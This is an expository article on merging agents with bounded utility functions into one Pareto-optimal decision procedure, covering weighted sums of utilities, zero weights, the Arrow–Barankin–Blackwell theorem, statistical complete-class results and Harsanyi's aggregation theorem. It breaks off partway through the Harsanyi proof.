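# Combining Several Agents with Bounded Utilities into One Pareto-Optimal Decision Procedure

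## Merging agents: utilities, lotteries and Pareto optimality

Several agents who want different things can still act through one decision procedure, called a merged agent. For example, business partners can appoint a manager, and two computer programs could pass their resources to a third that acts for both. A merged agent should at least be Pareto optimal, meaning that it never makes a choice when another available choice would be better for one of the original agents and worse for none. Decision theory (the study of rational choice) and welfare economics (the study of what makes one social outcome better than another) both deal with this problem, and engineers use much the same mathematics under the name multi-objective optimisation. In AI research, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* reports a common belief that an agent acting for two or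 more parties (its principals) should adopt a Pareto-optimal policy when their utility functions differ.

Pareto optimality rules out waste and little else. There are usually many Pareto-optimal outcomes, some better for one agent and some for another, so the founders of a merged agent need a kind of rule flexible enough to reach whichever outcome they settle on. A user of the discussion site LessWrong who writes as cousin_it gave a short answer in a comment on abramdemski's *Complete Class* (2018), a post about the foundations of decision theory. AIs with bounded utility functions that decide to merge, cousin_it suggested, can reach any point on the Pareto frontier like this:

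1. Allow weighted sums of the utility functions. These reach all the "pointy" points.
2. Allow a ranked list of such sums, in which each later sum only breaks ties left by the earlier ones (cousin_it's example is to maximise U+V and break ties by maximising U). These lists reach some points on the edges of flat parts.
3. Let the merging process choose at random which list to give the merged AI. This reaches the rest of the points on flat parts.

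Whether each step does its job is a matter for later sections. The terms need exact meanings first.

### Utility functions and lotteries

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A lottery is a choice that yields outcomes with stated probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. If a lottery yields outcomes x1, …, xn with probabilities p1, …, pn, its expected utility for an agent with utility function u is

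EU = p1 × u(x1) + … + pn × u(xn).

An agent with u(x) = 10 and u(y) = 4 therefore values a one-in-four chance of x, with y otherwise, at 5.5.

The classic argument for ranking lotteries by expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an agent whose preferences meet four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and does not rank them in a circle (transitivity). If lottery A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change the agent's preference between them (independence).

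The theorem fixes that function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, just as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its choices. A utility number expresses the agent's willingness to gamble. If its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, the agent is indifferent between an outcome with utility 0.7 and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. These numbers don't measure whether one agent wants its best outcome more than another agent wants its own.

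Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, applied this framework to two parties. Nash calls a lottery an "anticipation". In his example, a coin toss decides whether a Mr Smith gets a Buick or a Cadillac. For any two anticipations X and Y, and any probability p, the utility of getting X with probability p and Y otherwise is p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Y). Nash calls this the linearity of utility, and the form of everything below depends on it.

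### The feasible utility set and its frontier

Take two agents, A and B, who must choose among three outcomes. Outcome *a* is A's best and B's worst, *c* is the reverse, and *b* is a compromise. With A's utility written first and B's second,

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0.7, 0.7), *c* = (0, 1).

So A would trade *b* for a lottery with a 70% chance of *a* and a 30% chance of *c*, and B would trade it for a lottery with a 30% chance of *a* and a 70% chance of *c*.

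The feasible utility set contains every list of expected utilities, one number per agent, that some available choice or lottery yields. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) calls it the utility possibility set. The three outcomes are three points on a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. A coin toss between *a* and *b* gives A an expected utility of 0.85 and B 0.35, which is the midpoint of the line segment from *a* to *b*. Other odds give the other points on that segment, and lotteries over all three outcomes fill in the triangle between them.

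The same reasoning makes the feasible utility set convex in every case, meaning that the straight line segment between any two of its points lies inside it. If the agents can have lottery X or lottery Y, they can also have X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. By linearity, each agent i then expects p × u_i(X) + (1 − p) × u_i(Y). Since p is the same for all agents, the new utility point lies on the segment between the points for X and Y, at a position set by p.

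That last step fails when the agents disagree about the odds. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review a 1974 paper in which the game theorist Robert Aumann separated objective events, to which all players assign the same probability, from events such as horse races and elections, on which they may differ. Suppose A and B choose *a* if a certain horse wins and *c* if it loses. A thinks the horse has a 90% chance of winning, and B thinks it has only 20%. A then expects a utility of 0.9 and B expects 0.8. Both prefer the bet to *b*, and the point (0.9, 0.8) lies well outside the triangle. We assume that all agents agree on all probabilities until a later section takes up differing beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* similarly assumes a common prior, the condition under which a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed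 weights.

A point of the feasible utility set is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible point is higher for one agent and lower for none. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such points. Some authors use a weaker standard, which excludes a point only when another is better for *every* agent. Nash's condition on bargains is of this kind. The two standards can differ when one agent has nothing further to gain. If the options were (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), the weaker standard would allow (1, 0), although B could gain half a unit without making A worse off.

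In the example, the frontier consists of two edges of the triangle, from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. If a lottery gives some probability to both *a* and *c*, shifting equal amounts from each to *b* makes both agents better off. When ten percentage points move from each, every agent loses 0.1 from its favourite outcome and gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 from the compromise, a net gain of 0.04. So no lottery that uses both extremes is Pareto-optimal. The fair coin toss between *a* and *c*, for example, is worth (0.5, 0.5), which is worse for both agents than *b*. The remaining lotteries use *b* together with at most one extreme. They lie on edges that slope downwards, with the rest of the triangle below and to the left, so any change that helps one agent hurts the other. Along the line from *a* to *b*, B gains 7/3 of a unit for each unit A gives up, and from *b* to *c* only 3/7.

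Each of the two edges is a flat part of the frontier. The points *a*, *b* and *c* are corners, or extreme points, meaning feasible points that are not mixtures of other feasible points. A corner in this sense need not look sharp, since every point on the rim of a disc is one. Nash's own example has 512 outcomes, one for each way to divide nine goods between Bill, who starts with five, and Jack, who starts with four. With lotteries added, the resulting points fill a convex polygon. At one of its corners, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, gaining 12 units on his own utility scale while Jack gains 5 on his.

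### Bounded utilities and closed sets

The 2018 proposal is about agents with bounded utility functions, whose values stay between two finite limits. A lottery's expected utility is an average of these values, so it lies between the same limits and is finite even if the lottery has infinitely many possible prizes.

Without bounds, this can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the modern version of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives a prize worth 2^n units of utility if that happens on toss n. Each prize is finite, but the expected utility is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The mathematician Cramér saw in 1728 that a ceiling on value removes the difficulty. With a ceiling of 2^20, a little over a million units, the game is worth 21 units, one from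 each of the first twenty tosses and one from all the later tosses together. Conversely, if a utility function has no upper limit, someone can construct such a game by picking for each n an outcome worth at least 2^n and giving it probability 1/2^n. So utilities must be bounded for every conceivable lottery to have a finite value.

Some lotteries don't correspond to any point in a merged agent's feasible utility set because their expected utilities are infinite or undefined. Infinite expectations also can't be used to distinguish some lotteries. For example, adding one unit to every St Petersburg prize leaves the expectation infinite. The Pasadena game, a variant from 2004, has no expectation. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results in the order of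 the tosses gives about 0.69, but adding them in a different order can give any other number.

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a sharper argument that does not assume a utility function. Suppose there is a sequence of outcomes X0, X1, X2, … in which each step up is so large that the agent would always give up X_k for an even chance of X_(k+1) or X0. A lottery yields X0 with probability 1/2, X1 with probability 1/4, X2 with probability 1/8, and so on. If each outcome is replaced by the even chance that the agent prefers, every component improves, so the lottery as a whole should be better. But the new lottery also gives X0 with probability 1/2, X1 with 1/4, X2 with 1/8, and so on, so the original lottery would have to be strictly better than itself. The post regards giving up unbounded utilities as the easiest way out, while granting that people cannot simply reject their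 own preferences. An unbounded utility function does no harm, however, if the available lotteries make extreme outcomes improbable enough, and with only finitely many outcomes every utility function is bounded anyway.

Boundedness also keeps the feasible utility set within finite limits and lets us put every agent on a scale from 0 to 1. To do this, we subtract the lower limit of the agent's utilities from each utility and divide by the distance between the limits. (This distance is zero for an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes, but such an agent has no stake in the merger.) The running example is already on this scale. Rescaling is a convenient choice of zero and unit, and becomes a substantive assumption only if we then treat A's 1 and B's 1 as equally important.

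Bounded utilities do not guarantee that a Pareto-optimal choice exists. Let option n give both agents utility 1 − 1/n, for every positive integer n. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, but each option is worse for both agents than the next. Lotteries do not help, because any lottery over these options gives both agents an expected utility below 1, and a late enough option gives them more. The Pareto frontier is empty because the feasible utility set approaches the point (1, 1) without containing it.

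The set is not closed, meaning that it doesn't contain every point that its members approach. Nisan (2013), in *Proof of fungibility theorem*, notes that a set of utilities that is both closed and bounded always has a Pareto optimum. Every continuous function reaches a maximum on such a set, including the sum of the agents' utilities. The point where the sum is highest is Pareto optimal, because a change that helped one agent and hurt none would raise the sum above its maximum. Nash builds both properties into his model by assuming that the set is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Finitely many outcomes, with lotteries over them, always produce a closed set, so the problem arises only for agents with infinitely many options. Even then, the practical loss can be small. In the example above, option 1,000 falls short of the unattainable limit by one part in a thousand.

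A closed set can also lack corners if it is unbounded. Suppose A and B can transfer utility one for one without limit, so that the frontier is the whole line u_A + u_B = 0. Every point on it is Pareto-optimal, because whatever A gains B loses. None is a corner, since (t, −t) is the midpoint between (t + 1, −t − 1) and (t − 1, −t + 1). A proposal that begins with the "pointy" points therefore has none to begin with. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, uses a theorem from convex analysis that a closed convex set containing no complete straight line consists of mixtures of its corners, extended in any directions in which the set is infinite. A bounded set has no such directions, so if it is also closed and convex, each of its points is a mixture of corners. Bachtler adds that a set that is not closed may have no corners.

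### Allowing a point and singling it out

A rule can "reach" a point in two senses, and much of the disagreement about merged agents comes from confusing them. A rule that maximises some quantity *allows* every point that attains the maximum, and it *singles out* a point if no other point attains it. In the running example, the rule "maximise u_A + u_B" scores *a* at 1, *b* at 1.4 and *c* at 1. Any lottery that mixes them scores less than 1.4, so the rule singles out *b*. A point that some weighted sum singles out is called an exposed point.

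Now suppose A and B divide one unit of a good, and the utility of each equals its share. The frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the utilities sum to 1 at every point on it, so the same rule allows every division. If the founders had agreed on equal shares, instructing the merged agent to maximise the sum would not guarantee them, because giving everything to A also maximises the sum.

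The LessWrong exchange began with this point. abramdemski had argued that a collective decision must come from a positive weighted sum of the members' utilities. jessicata replied that the mathematics shows only that one can describe a Pareto-optimal outcome in those terms afterwards, as a "rationalization", and gave Nash's bargaining solution as a case where the outcome is reached by another method. The example of the divisible good supports this. If neither agent gets anything when talks fail, Nash's solution maximises the product u_A × u_B, which has a single maximum at equal shares. No weighted sum has its only maximum there, because with equal weights all divisions tie, and with unequal weights the agent with the larger weight takes the whole unit.

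A unique maximum of a weighted sum has the further advantage of always being Pareto-optimal, as *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) records. Any alternative that was better for one agent and worse for none would score at least as high, so it would be a second maximum. Without uniqueness, a maximum may fail to be Pareto-optimal if some agent has weight zero, because the merged agent then has no reason to spare that agent a pointless loss.

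The technical literature calls a point "supported" if it maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities, though definitions vary. Bachtler lets some of the weights be zero, while *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* requires all of them to be positive. Neither requires the maximum to be unique, so even if the outcome the founders want is supported, a merged agent with weights that permit it may choose another outcome that ties with it.

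## Weighted sums of utilities

The first step of cousin_it's proposal gives the merged agent a weighted sum of the original utility functions. With n agents and nonnegative weights w1, …, wn, not all zero, the merged agent maximises

w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + … + wn × un.

If the feasible utility set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximises a sum of this form for some choice of weights.

### The separating line

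Let U be the feasible utility set and p a Pareto-optimal point in it. Let Q be the set of all points, feasible or not, that are better than p for every agent. With two agents, Q is the region above and to the right of p. The proof has four steps.

1. U and Q have no point in common. A shared point would be feasible and better than p for everyone, so p would not be Pareto-optimal.
2. Both sets are convex: U because the agents can use lotteries, and Q because a mixture of two points that are better than p for everyone is also better for everyone. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, covers any two convex sets with no common point. With two agents, it guarantees a straight line with U on one side and Q on the other (with three agents, a plane). In algebra, there are numbers w1, …, wn, not all zero, and a threshold k such that the weighted sum is at most k everywhere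 in U and at least k everywhere in Q.
3. Since p lies in U, its weighted sum is at most k. But Q contains points as close to p as we like, such as the point that gives every agent a millionth of a unit more, so the weighted sum at p cannot be below k either. It equals k, and no feasible point scores higher.
4. No weight is negative. Suppose A's weight were −0.1. From any point in Q we can raise A's utility as far as we like without leaving Q, because Q includes points that are not feasible. Each extra unit for A would lower the weighted sum by 0.1, and eventually the sum would fall below k, which step 2 rules out.

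Without lotteries, step 2 can fail. abramdemski gives an example with three options worth (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). If the agents must pick one of the three, (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal because each alternative is worse for one of the agents. But no weighted sum selects it, because with weights that add up to 1, it always scores 2, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.5. If the agents can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two options, each has an expected utility of 5.5, so (2, 2) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

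The result is much older than the LessWrong discussion. Che and colleagues cite it from a standard economics textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance* (Bitran and Magnanti, 1977) traces the approach to work around 1950 in statistics, mathematical programming and economic planning. Nisan's proof is an appendix to the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, which credits an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong and applies the result to one person torn between several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. The person chooses a policy for the rest of their life, and random choices between policies serve as the lotteries.

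The same post describes the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics as virtually the same theorem under a different interpretation. Under that theorem's conditions, a competitive market can bring about any Pareto-optimal division of goods, provided people start with the right endowments. The theorem's proof separates sets of goods, whereas ours separates sets of utilities, and the numbers that define its separating plane are prices. Our weights work like those prices in that if A's weight is twice B's, the merged agent will take a unit of utility from A only if B gains at least two. Harsanyi's theorem, the subject of the next section, derives a weighted sum from a different premise, that the group's own choices maximise expected utility.

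### Weights in the running example

In the running example, the outcomes are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0.7, 0.7) and *c* = (0, 1). Let A's weight be w and B's be 1 − w. Then *a* scores w, *b* scores 0.7w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7, and *c* scores 1 − w. A lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, so no lottery scores higher than the best single outcome, and we only need to compare these three scores.

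| Weight on A | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | What maximises the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | below 0.3 | 0.7 | above 0.7 | *c* |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | the segment from *b* to *c* |
| between 0.3 and 0.7 | below 0.7 | 0.7 | below 0.7 | *b* |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | the segment from *a* to *b* |
| above 0.7 | above 0.7 | 0.7 | below 0.3 | *a* |

At w = 0.7, the merged agent treats one unit of A's utility as equal to 7/3 units of B's. B gains 7/3 units for each unit A loses along the line from *a* to *b*, so every point on the segment has the same score. The coin toss between *a* and *b*, which gives utilities (0.85, 0.35), scores 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7 and is among the maxima. But no choice of weights makes it the only maximum, because its score is always halfway between those of *a* and *b*. If those two scores differ, the higher one exceeds the coin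 toss's score, and if they are equal, all three points tie.

This matters to founders who negotiate over weights. Moving A's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, because the merged agent picks *b* either way. Moving it from 0.69 to 0.71 costs B everything. (Whether weights chosen for one decision also suit later decisions is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

### Weights of zero

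The separation argument yields nonnegative weights, some of which may be zero. If every weight is positive, any maximum of the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, and Bitran and Magnanti point out that this holds even when the set is not convex. A maximum is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal if any weight is zero.

Suppose the feasible set is the unit square, so that agents A and B can each get any utility from 0 to 1 whatever the other gets. The only Pareto-optimal point is (1, 1). If A's utility has weight 1 and B's has weight 0, every point on the right-hand edge of the square has the maximum weighted sum of 1. One of these points is (1, 0), where B gets nothing even though this doesn't benefit A.

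The obvious remedy is to ban zero weights, but the ban excludes some Pareto-optimal points. Let the feasible set be a quarter disc, consisting of all points with nonnegative utilities and u_A² + u_B² ≤ 1. Its frontier is the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, because A gets a full unit nowhere else. For any weights, the maximum is the point on the arc that lies in the direction of the weights:

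(w_A, w_B) / √(w_A² + w_B²).

If both weights are positive, both utilities at the maximum are positive. Only weights with w_B = 0 lead to (1, 0).

Starting from (1, 0), B can gain utility while A loses very little. Moving to (0.995, 0.1) gives B about 20 units for each unit A loses, and moving only to (0.99995, 0.01) gives B about 200. This ratio grows without limit as the move gets smaller, so however small a positive real weight B has, some move away from (1, 0) increases the weighted sum. *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that weights from the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely small numbers, do cover such cases.

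Both difficulties can arise at the same point. Che and colleagues describe two agents who divide one unit of each of two divisible goods. A cares only about the first good and gets utility equal to the amount. B's utility is the square root of B's amount of the first good plus B's amount of the second. If A gets all of the first good and B all of the second, their utilities are (1, 1), which is Pareto-optimal. Giving B a hundredth of the first good would lower A's utility by 0.01 and raise B's by √0.01 = 0.1. Smaller transfers give B even more utility per unit A loses, so a merged agent that puts any positive weight on B will not choose (1, 1). With a weight of zero on B, the merged agent gives A all of the first good but has no reason to give B the second, and could throw it away and leave B with nothing.

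No weighted sum has (1, 1) as its only maximum in this economy, although the point is a corner of the feasible set. cousin_it's claim that weighted sums reach all the "pointy" points therefore holds only if reaching a point means making it one of the maxima, possibly tied with others. Breaking ties in B's favour, as in the second step of the proposal, selects (1, 1) here.

For any convex feasible set, the three groups of points are nested:

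positive-weight maxima ⊆ Pareto optima ⊆ nonnegative-weight maxima.

The quarter disc has a Pareto optimum that is not a positive-weight maximum, and the unit square has nonnegative-weight maxima that are not Pareto-optimal. The nonnegative-weight maxima, the largest group, are exactly the points that meet the weaker standard from the previous section, under which a point fails only if some alternative is better for every agent. The four-step proof shows that every point meeting this standard is such a maximum, because it assumes nothing else about p. Conversely, every such maximum meets the standard, because a change that helped every agent would raise any sum with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Che and colleagues report that the economist Menahem Yaari adopted this weaker standard in 1981 to get an exact match with weighted sums, and they consider it less satisfactory as an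 ideal.

In some settings, maximising a weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal result even when some weights are zero. If the feasible set is strictly convex, meaning that the midpoint of any two of its points lies in its interior, a weighted sum reaches its maximum at only one point, so a wasteful point can't tie with a better one. Che and colleagues prove a similar result for economies in which every agent has a concave utility function and always wants more of every good. Suppose the merged agent maximises a sum that gives B no weight, and B could still gain at nobody's expense. B would own some goods in the improved allocation. Giving those goods to an agent with a positive weight would raise the sum above its maximum, which is impossible. An agent with zero weight may therefore end up with nothing, but only because other agents are using the goods.

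When the number of outcomes is finite, the Pareto optima are exactly the positive-weight maxima. To see why for two agents with utilities between 0 and 1, suppose p is Pareto-optimal and maximises A's utility. Any outcome that gives A as much as p does gives B no more than p does. Every other outcome gives A less, and since there are finitely many, there is a smallest shortfall, g. Suppose A has a weight of 1 and B has a positive weight smaller than g. B's utility then adds less than g to any outcome's score, which is too little to make up the shortfall, so p is still a maximum. In the running example, A's second-best outcome is 0.3 below A's best, and *a* is still selected with weights of 1 and 0.29. The quarter disc has no smallest shortfall, because it has corners as close to (1, 0) as we like.

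### The Arrow–Barankin–Blackwell theorem

In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved a theorem that Bitran and Magnanti state as follows: if the feasible set is convex and compact, every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points that maximise sums with all weights positive. In the quarter disc, the sum with weights (1, 0.1) is maximised at about (0.995, 0.0995), and the sum with weights (1, 0.01) at about (0.99995, 0.01). As the weight on B shrinks towards 0, the maximising point approaches (1, 0).

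The original proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For a Pareto-optimal point p, consider a game in which a Chooser picks a feasible point u and a Weigher picks weights that add up to 1, each at least some small positive number ε. The Chooser gains, and the Weigher loses, the weighted sum at u minus the weighted sum at p. By the minimax theorem, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching.

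The Chooser's equilibrium move, u_ε, is a best reply to the Weigher's weights, so it maximises a sum of utilities with positive weights. The Chooser could have picked p and received 0, so the equilibrium payment is at least 0. No other permitted weights would lower the payment, so u_ε scores at least as high as p under every permitted set of weights.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the points u_ε have at least one feasible limit point, because they all lie in a compact set. This limit point scores at least as high as p under every set of positive weights. If it were worse than p for some agent, it would score lower than p under weights that put nearly all the weight on that agent. It is therefore at least as good as p for every agent, and since p is Pareto-optimal, it must be p.

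Che and colleagues note that the theorem also implies the finite case for any number of agents. With finitely many outcomes and lotteries over them, the feasible set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart, so it has finitely many faces (corners, edges and flat sides). For any choice of positive weights, the maxima form a complete face, so the set of all positive-weight maxima is a union of finitely many faces. Such a union contains all its limit points. Every Pareto optimum is a limit of positive-weight maxima, so it must be one itself.

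So far we have considered points that a weighted sum allows, but founders who want it to single out an outcome can get a similar assurance for corners. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026), a paper on programs that make random choices, proves that in the compact convex sets it studies, every Pareto-optimal corner is a limit of exposed points, each of which is the only maximizer of some weighted sum. The proof adds to the feasible set every point that the agents could reach by throwing utility away. A Pareto-optimal corner remains a corner of the larger set, so by a classical theorem of Straszewicz, that set has exposed points as close to the corner as we like. The weights that expose these points must all be positive. If an agent's weight were negative, throwing away some of its utility would raise the sum, and if the weight were zero, doing so would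 create a tie, which an exposed point rules out. In the two-good economy, then, positive weights can single out points as close as we like to (1, 1), though not (1, 1) itself.

Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gave a new proof of the 1953 theorem and used the theorem to show that the Pareto optima of a closed convex set form a contractible set, meaning one that can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. Such a set is all in one piece, so founders can move from any Pareto-optimal outcome to any other by gradual concessions, passing only through Pareto-optimal outcomes.

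The converse of the Arrow–Barankin–Blackwell theorem fails for three or more agents. The standard counterexample is a "tilted cone", which Che and colleagues adapt from the 1953 paper and from Bitran and Magnanti. In a simple version with three agents A, B and C, the feasible utilities are the points of the quarter disc for A and B with C at 0, the point V = (0, 1, 1), and all lotteries over these points.

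With weights (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), the point (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and V scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Further along the arc, (0.28, 0.96, 0) scores 1 with weights (0.28, 0.96, 0.02), and V scores 0.98. Each of these points is the only maximum for its weights, so each is Pareto-optimal. Pareto-optimal points chosen in the same way further along the arc approach (0, 1, 0), but that point is not Pareto-optimal, because V is just as good for A and B and gives C one unit more.

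Every point on the way to the limit gives A slightly more utility than V does. At (0.02, 0.9998, 0), for example, switching to V would lower A's utility by 0.02, raise B's very slightly and raise C's from 0 to 1. A Pareto-optimal merged agent can still prefer this point to V if C's weight is tiny compared with A's, which is itself small. At the limit, switching to V would no longer reduce A's utility, so staying there leaves C worse off without benefiting anyone. A merged agent whose weights are all positive never chooses exactly the limit point, so the counterexample does not make positive weights unsafe. But it does show that Pareto optimality cannot be defined as "being a limit of positive-weight maxima".

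With two agents, every limit of positive-weight maxima is Pareto-optimal, and Che and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose positive-weight maxima approach a point u that is not Pareto-optimal. If the weights converge to positive values, u maximises the sum with those weights and so is Pareto-optimal, a contradiction. So one weight, say B's, must shrink to zero. Then u gives A the highest feasible utility, and some feasible point v gives A the same and B more. Each of the approaching points is Pareto-optimal and gives A no more than v does, so it must give B at least as much as v does. But v gives B more than u does, so these points cannot approach u.

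The limits fit into the chain as follows:

positive-weight maxima ⊆ Pareto optima ⊆ limits of positive-weight maxima ⊆ nonnegative-weight maxima.

All these results assume finitely many agents. *ABB theorems* (Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina, 2025) constructs a set in an infinite-dimensional space, with one dimension per agent, that has a Pareto-optimal point separated from all the others. This point does not maximize any weighted sum with positive weights, and it is not a limit of points that do. Nobody merges infinitely many agents, but the same mathematics has another use in which an infinite list is more natural.

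### States of the world in place of agents

Statisticians study decisions whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, such as whether a drug works. A decision rule has an expected loss in each state, called its risk. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has a lower risk in at least one state and no higher risk in any. This is Pareto optimality with states in place of agents, and abramdemski's post builds on this correspondence.

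| Merging agents | Statistical decisions |
|---|---|
| an agent | a possible state of the world |
| an agent's expected utility | minus the risk in that state |
| a lottery between choices | a randomised decision rule |
| Pareto-optimal | admissible |
| weights | prior probabilities of the states |
| maximising a weighted sum | minimising expected loss under a prior |

Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities without changing any choice. A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is Pareto-dominated by some rule inside it. Complete class theorems identify such sets, typically the rules that are optimal for some prior. In the finite setting that abramdemski considers, the separation argument proves that every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. abramdemski states this as an equivalence, but the converse can fail in the same way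 as in the unit square, because a prior that gives a state probability zero allows rules that do needlessly badly in that state.

The two problems differ despite the parallel. A prior gives the probability of each state of the world, only one of which is actual, whereas the members of a merger all exist and their weights set how much each of them counts. abramdemski calls the match "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that a shared derivation does not make social utility and expected utility the same thing.

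The post originally made the stronger claim that every admissible rule is optimal for a prior that gives *every* state a positive probability. In a comment, jessicata refuted this with a forecasting problem. A forecaster states a probability p that a coin will land heads and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, which is p² if it lands tails and (1 − p)² if it lands heads. (The comment swaps the two penalties, but its argument is clear.) Always stating p = 0 is admissible, because any other forecast has a higher penalty when the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who gives heads a prior probability q minimises the expected penalty by stating p = q, so p = 0 is optimal only for a prior that gives heads zero probability.

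This example resembles the quarter disc, with a slightly different curve. Raising the forecast probability of heads from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty for tails and subtracts 0.0199 from the penalty for heads, which lowers the expected penalty for anyone who gives heads a probability above about half a percent. For someone who gives heads a smaller positive probability, a smaller increase in the forecast would still lower the expected penalty.

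abramdemski accepted the objection and located the error. The hyperplane theorem guarantees only that the weighted sum is no higher on one side than on the other, which leaves room for weights of zero. abramdemski added that the stronger claim might survive if the number of actions is finite, but did not know how to prove it. The result for finitely many outcomes settles the matter in its favour. With finitely many states, observations and actions, there are finitely many rules that do not randomise, and the possible lists of risks are mixtures of the lists for those rules. Every admissible rule is then optimal for some prior that excludes no state. If the forecaster must choose from 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, a forecast of 0% is optimal for anyone who gives heads a probability between zero and half a percent.

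## Harsanyi's theorem on groups that maximise expected utility

The separation argument starts with one Pareto-optimal point and finds weights that fit it. It requires no assumptions about how the merged agent makes decisions, and the weights may differ for another set of options. John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started instead with the group's preferences. Suppose the merged agent ranks all lotteries by expected utility and, whenever all its members rank two lotteries the same way, it does too. Its utility function is then a weighted sum of theirs, with the same weights for every choice.

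### The three premises

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, states the theorem for finitely many outcomes, with three premises:

1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, member i then has a utility function u_i.
2. The merged agent's preferences satisfy the same four conditions, so it has a utility function v.
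3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are numbers w1, …, wn and k such that

v = w1 × u1 + … + wn × un + k.

The constant k makes no difference to any choice. The weights may be negative, because the third premise covers only cases of indifference.

Most of the controversial content is in the second premise. Completeness requires the merged agent to rank any two lotteries, including pairs where A gains and B loses. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) discusses an argument by the philosopher John Broome that this already presupposes a way to compare the members' gains. On Broome's reading, the theorem adds only the form of the comparison, a fixed rate of exchange between one member's utility and another's. Completeness can also be dropped without weakening the result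 much. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) lets the merged agent leave some pairs unranked. If the members' own preferences are complete, the merged agent then has a set of weighted sums, and it ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every sum in the set is at least as high for the first lottery as for the second.

Independence prevents the merged agent from preferring a coin toss between *a* and *c* to either one, even if the toss seems fairer. A later section discusses this fairness objection. Continuity excludes the lexicographic lists described in the next section. The theorem also assumes that the members agree about probabilities, and it fails in general when their beliefs differ.

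### A proof for finitely many outcomes

We can write each utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome. On the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* of the running example, u_A is (1, 0.7, 0) and u_B is (0, 0.7, 1). The product of two rows is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If we also write a lottery's probabilities as a row, the product of that row with u_i is the lottery's expected utility for member i. Hänni's proof goes as follows.

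1. Split v into two parts. The first is a combination of the members' rows and the constant row (1, 1, …, 1). The second is a remainder r whose product with each of those rows is zero. Such a split always exists, just as one can drop a perpendicular from a point to a plane.
2. The product of r with the constant row is zero, so the entries of r add up to zero. Take the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, and add a small multiple ε × r to its probabilities. They still add up to 1, and if ε is small enough none is negative, so the result is another lottery.
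3. Every member is indifferent between the two lotteries, because the product of u_i and r is zero.
4. By Pareto indifference, the merged agent is indifferent too. But its expected utility has changed by ε times the product of v and r, which equals ε times the sum of the squares of r's entries. This is zero only if every entry of r is zero, so v has no remainder and is a combination of the other rows.

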